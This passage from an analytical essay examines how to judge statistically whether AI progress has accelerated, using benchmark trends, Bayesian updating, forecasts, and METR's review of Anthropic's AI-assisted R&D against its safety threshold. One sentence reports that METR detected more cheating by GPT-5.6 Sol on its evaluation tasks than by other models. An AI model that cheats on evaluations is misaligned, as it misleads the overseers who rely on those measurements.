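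Averaging avoids this bias but can hide a real improvement. If a model is 7 months ahead on three exploit-writing benchmarks and on trend on twelve others, its average lead is 1.4 months and its median lead is zero. The average may be enough for someone interested in general progress, but a government preparing for cyberattacks should look at the three benchmarks separately, provided it chose that group before seeing the scores.

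It therefore makes sense to group the benchmarks by skill, average within each group, and report every group's result, including those on trend. To avoid understating the error range, an analyst can resample the earlier models once per round and use the same sample for every benchmark, so that errors the benchmarks share don't cancel out. Separately resampling whole groups of benchmarks shows how much the overall result depends on any one skill.

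## How far one point should move a forecast

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.33 points above the line through the 11 earlier ECI records, with a p-value of 0.09. Although this result isn't statistically significant, a forecaster can use it to raise the probability of an acceleration without announcing a new trend. Someone who gave an acceleration a 10% chance before the release can give it 15% or 40% afterwards, and a short calculation shows roughly how large the increase should be.

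### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. A forecaster has prior odds before seeing the score and posterior odds afterwards, and Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed score under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

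Take the hypothesis that the rate of progress doubled on 5 March 2026. It predicts that a model released on 23 April will be 1.8 points above the old line, while the old trend predicts no gap. The standard error of prediction is 1.24 points in both cases, so the actual score was 0.43 standard errors from the first prediction and 1.88 from the second. On a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is

exp((1.88² − 0.43²) / 2) = 5.3

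The t distribution, which is more suitable with only 11 earlier models, gives a ratio of 4.7. A ratio of about 5 turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9, so a 10% chance becomes 36%. The same ratio should move someone who started at 2% to 9%, and someone who started at 50% to 83%.

The size of the update depends heavily on the standard error. If the analyst increases it to 1.71 points to allow for GPT-5.5 Pro's unusually wide error bar, the ratio falls to 2.4 and a 10% chance rises to only 21%.

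A 10% prior is also high. The ECI records contain one well-supported change of slope in the 51 months from December 2021 to March 2026. At that rate, the chance of another change within a given seven weeks is about 3%, and this score would raise it to 13%. A forecaster needs some other reason to start with a higher prior, such as evidence that AI tools were already speeding up research.

### A jump explains the score equally well

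So far, the only alternative to the doubled rate has been the old trend. A one-time jump of 1.8 points in March predicts the same April score as the doubled rate, so the two explanations share whatever probability the old trend loses. The table starts with a 10% chance for each, then adds a second score, from Claude Fable 5, which was 1.4 points above the same line on 9 June.

| Hypothesis | Before April | After GPT-5.5 Pro | Expected lead in June (points) | After Fable 5 |
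|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 80% | 44% | 0.7 | 55% |
| One-time jump | 10% | 28% | 2.0 | 37% |
| Doubled rate | 10% | 28% | 3.7 | 7% |

GPT-5.5 Pro raises the doubled rate to 28% instead of 36%, and only the next record can separate it from the jump. (Even the old trend predicts a small lead in June, since GPT-5.5 Pro's high score suggests that the line itself runs a little too low.)

Fable 5's lead was much too small for a doubling, and it cut the chance of one from 28% to 7%, below its starting value. Anyone who had announced a new trend in April would have had good reason to retract the claim seven weeks later.

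A milder or later speed-up remained possible, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored about four points above Epoch's trend. How far that score should move a forecast depends mainly on the width of the prediction interval. Epoch's 90% interval extends about six points above the line, which implies a standard error of 3.7 points. Even a rival hypothesis that predicted the score exactly would be favored over the trend by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the standard error were half as large, the ratio could be as high as 10.

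### Rivals chosen after the score

After a release, anyone can construct a hypothesis that predicts the score exactly. For GPT-5.5 Pro, that hypothesis would be that the rate rose to 2.3 times the old one on 5 March. Its likelihood ratio against the old trend is 5.8, the highest any hypothesis with the same standard error can reach. An analyst who fits the hypothesis to the score will always get the maximum ratio for that score, even when nothing has changed.

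The doubled rate comes close to the maximum, so it deserves some suspicion too. Doubling is a natural choice, but another analyst might have chosen tripling. A forecaster can avoid this problem by spreading the prior over every rate that seemed plausible before the release. Suppose an acceleration was equally likely to mean 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 times the old rate. The likelihood ratios are 1.9, 3.0, 5.3, 3.5 and 0.3, and their average is 2.8. A 10% chance that progress had sped up by some amount then becomes 24%. Spreading the prior over several start dates as well would usually lower the ratio further.

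The maximum likelihood ratio also limits how far a barely significant score should move a forecast. For a score z standard errors from the line, it is exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 at the usual 5% threshold of z = 1.96. A score at that threshold therefore can't favour any such rival by more than about 7 to 1, and a forecaster who gave the rival a 10% probability beforehand should end at 43% or lower.

### Testing every new release

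Suppose the trend had never changed, and an analyst had run a one-sided 5% test after each of the 17 changes of leader that The Decoder counted on the ECI. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

Most people track more than one measure. With three measures there are 51 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 93%. If the analyst also compares each model with its own company's trend line, there are 102 tests and a false alarm is almost certain. Related tests tend to give false alarms together, so the true figures are lower, but someone who follows every release will eventually see a "significant" departure from an unchanged trend.

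The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 17 tests, the threshold for each is about 0.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro would then have needed a lead of about 4.5 points, or four months, instead of its actual two. This correction limits false alarms but makes real accelerations easier to miss. It also treats each model separately, so five modest leads in a row would never count as acceleration.

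Medical researchers have a similar problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used rule that requires very strong evidence at early checks and less at later ones. With five planned checks and an overall error rate of 5%, the effect must be at least 4.6 standard errors at the first check but only 2.04 at the last. Unlike a trial, a series of AI releases has no planned end.

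Likelihood ratios provide a rule that works without one:

1. Fix the rival hypothesis in advance, including its start date and rate.
2. After each release, calculate how much more probable the score was under the rival than under the old trend, given the earlier scores.
3. Multiply the result into a running product that starts at 1.
4. Raise the alarm if the product ever reaches 20.

If the old trend holds and the analyst has modelled the scatter correctly, the chance that the product *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many models come out. In the test for a doubling on 5 March, the product was 5.3 after GPT-5.5 Pro and fell to about 1.2 after Fable 5, so it never reached 20 and there was no alarm.

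For large accelerations, this protection delays detection only slightly. If the rate doubled, a single new record set a little under three months after the change would have an even chance of taking the product to 20, compared with two and a half months for an ordinary test. An analyst who watches several measures, companies or start dates can keep one product for each and claim an acceleration when their *average* reaches 20. The guarantee holds even if the measures are closely related, but it fails if the analyst resets a product to 1 after a disappointing release or drops a measure that shows no acceleration.

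### What each mistake costs

The 5% is only a convention. How much evidence someone should demand depends on what a false alarm would cost them compared with a late detection. Let F be the cost of acting when nothing has changed and M the cost of waiting when progress has sped up. With a probability p of acceleration, acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M)

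A safety team may lose a few weeks to extra tests after a false alarm, but its safeguards may end up a generation behind the models if it detects an acceleration late. If late detection is four times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act when the probability of an acceleration exceeds 20%. From a prior of 10%, that takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. GPT-5.5 Pro's score would have been enough in April, even with a one-time jump included among the rival explanations, and the team could have relaxed again in June after Fable 5's score.

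For a journalist, by contrast, a false report of acceleration is worse than a late one, because the headline is hard to take back, while the same story is still news a few months later. If the false report is nine times as bad as the late one, the journalist should wait until the probability of acceleration reaches 90%. From the same starting probability, that takes a likelihood ratio of 81, which one ordinary record will rarely provide.

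Forecasters don't need a threshold, since they can publish the probability itself. Many tournaments score them by the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 28% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.20 for saying 28%, 0.28 for rounding down to 0% and 0.72 for rounding up to 100%.

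A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy became relevant in November. The policy treats a doubling of the overall rate of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR's investigation of the company used Anthropic's index and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Based on that estimate alone, the chance that the ratio is at least 2 is somewhat over a third. That is too low for a journalist to report that the threshold has been crossed, but high enough that a safety team should probably act as if it has. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought it looked as though the threshold had been crossed.

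Outsiders can't do much better than this rough calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't calculate likelihood ratios for evidence they haven't seen, so they have to judge how far to trust METR.

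### Forecasts recorded in advance

People's forecasts are a second way to judge how surprising a score is, and nobody can refit them after the score comes out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked three groups for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast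 for the end of December and only slightly below the other two.

This is less surprising than it seems, because the forecasts were well below the trend. The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. AISI's fit to the 80% horizons before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, which would have led to about 6 hours by the same date. The median expert didn't expect a horizon of 8 hours until 2030, but the same trend would reach it within six months of Mythos Preview. The result is therefore strong evidence against the slowdown that the panel expected, but much weaker evidence of acceleration.

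Todd had recorded a forecast that tests acceleration better than the panel's, because it follows from the claim that Mythos Preview had broken the trend, while the panel's medians mix many people's views about many things. He converted the model's score on Anthropic's index into an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two. The measured horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which was remarkably high by the panel's forecast but almost one doubling short of Todd's.

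In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a fifth of her probability above 40. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were slightly lower on 1 February, giving a 53% chance of more than 20 hours in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her forecast "already seemed clearly too conservative".

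She could change her mind without believing in a faster trend. Going from 12 hours in February to 24 hours by December would take only one more doubling in ten months. A new record raises the starting level, and the best score so far can't go down, so a forecast for the end of the year should move a lot. The slope should move much less. Adding GPT-5.5 Pro to the 11 earlier ECI records raises their slope from 13.4 to 14.0 points a year, or about 4%. Todd was right about the slope when he expected a single data point to have "a minimal effect on the best guess trend".

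The 50% forecasts may not resolve clearly. METR's old task suite gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview and no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The new suite contains different tasks from those the forecasters had in mind. Anyone recording a forecast now should name the task suite and say how the forecast will be scored if the result is only a lower bound.

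A detailed scenario can also serve as a recorded forecast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI progress up to the end of 2027 with many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. They still had some choice in how to score the predictions. They averaged over categories, but averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75% in February.

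### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and regularly publishes revised forecasts. On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their estimates of how fast METR's time horizon was currently doubling. Both had used 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed his to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, for three reasons:

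- METR's enlarged task suite showed a faster trend than the old one.
- New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.
- They had looked more closely at the doubling time that the existing data implied.

The new models mattered because they were on a fast trend line that Lifland and Kokotajlo had only partly expected to hold, even though none of the models was above it. A forecaster who expects a trend to slow down should update the forecast when it doesn't.

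Kokotajlo reacted more strongly to one model, Opus 4.6, in another part of his forecast. He had thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to become an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. He cut this requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about half a year. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

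Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) changed their forecast dates only slightly but relied less on time horizons. It gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had put this uplift at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times with Mythos Preview. The gain over working without AI had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

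They didn't extrapolate that pace, because the second survey was about a model that they considered above trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* instead treats Mythos Preview as if it had come out when the long-term trend on Anthropic's index would have reached its score. The doubling time then lengthens to about 3.5 months. This is a sensible way to use an outlier: it keeps the information about what such a model can do but doesn't let its early arrival set the pace. (Kokotajlo used 5 months in the end, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.)

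Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they write that all of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

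METR's report moved the forecasters more than any benchmark score had because METR had guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. A speed-up caused by AI would probably last and grow with each generation of models, unlike the effect of a burst of training compute. Forecasters can therefore use evidence about the cause to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress when benchmark scores are not enough.

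Still, more than a year is a large shift to base on one partly redacted report. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and it gave little weight to employees' claims that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

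Evidence from OpenAI points to slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Naam argues that the agents' 80% horizon on real work like this grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI also keeps its own version of the ECI, on which progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's figure for the public index is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the rate had doubled from 14 to 28 in March 2026, the average since August 2025 would have reached about 21 by autumn. The two indices may not share a scale, but if a doubling has happened, it was probably at Anthropic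 and not across the field.

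## What a claim of acceleration should state

METR's November report on Anthropic contains a statistical claim and a causal one. The statistical claim is that scores on the company's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The causal claim is that AI produced about 80% of the speed-up. A chart of scores can support only the statistical claim, because the line would steepen in the same way if Anthropic had hired more researchers, bought more chips or had an unusually good idea.

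### Anthropic's own criterion

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress speeds up dramatically (for example, doubles) for reasons related to automation. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it wanted to isolate the acceleration attributable to AI, because the danger is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. By July, the company was looking for a *sustained* doubling attributable to AI.

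People can read this criterion in two ways, and METR's figures lead to different conclusions under each. On the stricter reading, AI alone must have doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. For AI alone to raise it to 2, the total would have to reach 2.25, and METR's interval implies only a 15 to 20% chance that it has. On the looser reading, the total pace must have roughly doubled, with AI as the likely main reason, and METR's estimate is almost exactly at that threshold. Anyone who announces that Anthropic has or hasn't met the criterion should therefore say which reading they are using.

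Anthropic first checks whether overall progress has accelerated, reasoning that if it hasn't, AI can't be accelerating it. This is mostly sensible, but AI could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in computing power, and the trend would then look unchanged. A modest acceleration can also take a year or more to show up in the scores.

### Four reasons for not crediting AI

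When Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, the company gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

The most direct argument was that Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and confirmed that AI had not helped them significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, though it gave some external reviewers more detail. Interviews can also miss small, widespread benefits. If AI saves every researcher an hour a day, nobody will name it as the source of a breakthrough. METR's later investigation lends the argument some support, since it found that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

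Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not the research it will later speed up. Staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so the model can have contributed little to its own score. This argument is easy to follow and correct, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as the cause of the rise, and earlier Claude models could still have caused it. The argument also means that a threshold based on scores will trigger a warning about one generation late.

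The third reason was that progress doesn't speed up by the same factor as researchers' productivity. Staff had reported being about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview, but a promising idea also needs large experiments, which take computing power that faster coding doesn't supply. Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

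Suppose that multiplying productivity by u multiplies the pace of progress by u^ε. Anthropic stated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, which implies an ε of about 0.19. Todd estimated that multiplying productivity by 1.6 would multiply the pace by 1.2, which implies an ε of about 0.39. The table shows the speedup each value implies for three productivity gains.

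| Productivity gain | Pace of progress if ε = 0.19 | Pace of progress if ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Todd's preferred figure for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (staff survey, April) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times (staff polls, October) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Anthropic's conclusion in April holds with either value. By October, the conclusion depends on ε, for which Anthropic gave no figure in the April card. It also depends on whether the staff's estimates are even roughly right.

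There are good reasons to doubt reported speed-ups from AI. In a randomised trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment and found that developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

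METR researcher Kwa (2026) based his estimate not on self-reports but on Anthropic's statement that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling output would make progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast under the two values of ε above.

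Anthropic's last reason was that early reports of AI breakthroughs had turned out to be exaggerated. In the first weeks, several staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that looking mainly at positive claims biased the check, which could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones. It didn't identify the claims, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

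Anthropic gave most weight to its impression from daily use that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) thought a similar argument in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the staff survey was too small and crude to show much, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced anyone. Anthropic addressed that possibility in April but called it unlikely by default.

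### How the estimate rose

In July, Anthropic reported that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mainly in engineering and less in research judgement, but had not produced a sustained doubling. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the company's index and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the error bars. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration in these scores.

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from almost none in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The increase shows that researchers are handing over more work, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive, because the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones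 that hold up progress.

The published estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure in November was 1.9. As Infobae explains, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. An outsider who repeated the analysis with public models would therefore get a lower estimate without having made a mistake.

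METR's estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 across analysis choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

### Rival causes and what would separate them

Todd's rival explanations for Mythos Preview's lead all predict a high score in April 2026, but they predict different things afterwards.

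| Explanation | Later observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The lead shrinks when evaluators score the model on new tasks, and the next record is back near the old line |
| Catching up | Anthropic's progress slows to the pace of the field once its models are in front |
| Unusually large training run | The lead stays constant, and company records show a one-time rise in computing power |
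| General skills at long tasks | Progress on long tasks speeds up at every company, including those whose researchers use AI little |
| AI-assisted research | Progress per researcher and per unit of computing power keeps rising as the company's internal models improve |

Some of these observations are now available. Catching up was part of the explanation, but Anthropic did not slow to the field's pace after taking the lead in June, if its unreleased models are counted. Todd's evidence for a large training run was that Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor. METR, which saw Anthropic's records, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. This considerably weakens the compute explanation, though a single large run could still account for part of Mythos Preview's own lead.

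The explanation based on general skills is harder to test. Its supporters argue that a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's article objected that people don't work like this, since a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. If general skills were the main cause, other companies should have sped up as well, but OpenAI's figures for its own agents don't clearly show this.

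AI-assisted research fits the later results best, partly because the speed-up grew as Anthropic's internal models improved. But more than one explanation could be true. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025 but AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The strongest test would be an experiment in which some research teams worked without the newest models for a few months, though no company has an obvious incentive to run one.

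### Wording that matches the evidence

The following phrases run from the weakest claim to the strongest, and each needs all the evidence for any weaker claim that it includes.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Earliest it can be justified |
|---|---|---|
| "Above the central estimate" | A score above a line fitted without the new model | Release day |
| "Outside the prediction interval" | A score beyond that interval, with an allowance for the other models and measures tested | Release day |
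| "A jump in level" | Later records that stay about equally far above the old line | After one or two more records |
| "A faster rate" | Later records whose lead keeps growing, and a range of slope ratios that excludes 1 even after a search for the breakpoint | Usually after two or three more records |
| "A faster rate caused by AI" | A faster rate, plus evidence of how fast progress would have been without AI | After someone has examined data from inside the company |

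A jump and a faster rate are alternatives, so a faster rate doesn't need evidence of a jump first.

In April, Anthropic wrote that its "capability trajectory bent upward in the period leading to Claude Mythos Preview". A bend means a faster rate of improvement, but the evidence was one model far above the company's own trend, so this wording overstated the acceleration. A few lines earlier, Anthropic had written more accurately that the model "appears to be above" the previous trend. Scores from later models, which nobody had in April, have made a bend more likely.

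Anthropic's public risk report in August erred in the other direction. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes it as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed the factor was 1.3. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's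 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's November conclusion is a good example. METR wrote that Anthropic is "likely" improving its models at "around twice" the earlier rate, limited this claim to well-specified tasks, and added that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The Indian Express shortened this, in bold, to "Pace of progress has doubled". The article later gives the confidence interval for the index, but someone who read only the bold text would think the doubling was a measured fact about all of Anthropic's progress.

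METR's causal claim deserves more caution than its statistical one because of Anthropic's redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

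### Tests announced in advance

Todd ended his spring article with five questions for the following three months. Listing them in advance made it harder for him or anyone else to cherry-pick later results.

The first was whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours, but the measured horizon was about half that.

Todd also asked whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. The next two records, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were above the central estimate but inside the prediction interval. Todd had not said whether "above trend" meant above the central estimate or above the interval, so the result can't settle the question.

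METR's survey in May and Kwa's analysis in July partly met his request for better estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The survey relied on self-reports, the analysis relied on a disputed assumption about code, and their estimates did not converge.

The remaining indicators were economic. Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold pace. This test is well specified because three months of growth would add about 78% in the first case and 32 to 41% in the second. He also asked whether the price of renting AI chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of decline, would keep rising. Both measure demand for AI more than the speed of research. Popular coding tools could push up revenue and chip prices even if the next model took as long to build as the last one.

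The test also covered only three months, and even a doubled rate could easily go undetected for that long. The modest results by July were therefore weak evidence against the acceleration that METR reported in November.

### What to disclose

A report that calls a model above trend, or progress faster, should give readers enough to repeat the calculation:

- **Data.** Name the measure, its edition and the models in the fit. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April but 158.3 in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to R&D World, although its lead over Opus 4.7 hardly changed.
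- **Dates.** Say when the trend starts, where the fit stops and what counts as a release. If the analyst chose any of these after seeing the new score, say that too.
- **Curve.** Give the formula, the scale of the vertical axis and the result from at least one reasonable alternative.
- **Interval.** State whether the range is the model's error bar, a confidence band or a prediction interval, and at what percentage.
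- **Comparisons.** Count every model, measure, breakpoint and company the analyst looked at, including those that showed nothing.
- **Cause.** If the report credits AI, list the other inputs the analyst examined and say which evidence readers can't see.
- **A result that would change the verdict.** Give a number and a date.

GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 161.7 on the ECI on 23 April 2026. A straight line through the 11 record models from September 2024 to March 2026 predicted 159.4, with a 95% prediction interval from 156.6 to 162.2. The score was above the central estimate but not distinguishable from the old trend in a two-sided test of one model. A record above 164.0 on 9 June would have been outside the interval for that date and would have changed the verdict. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5.
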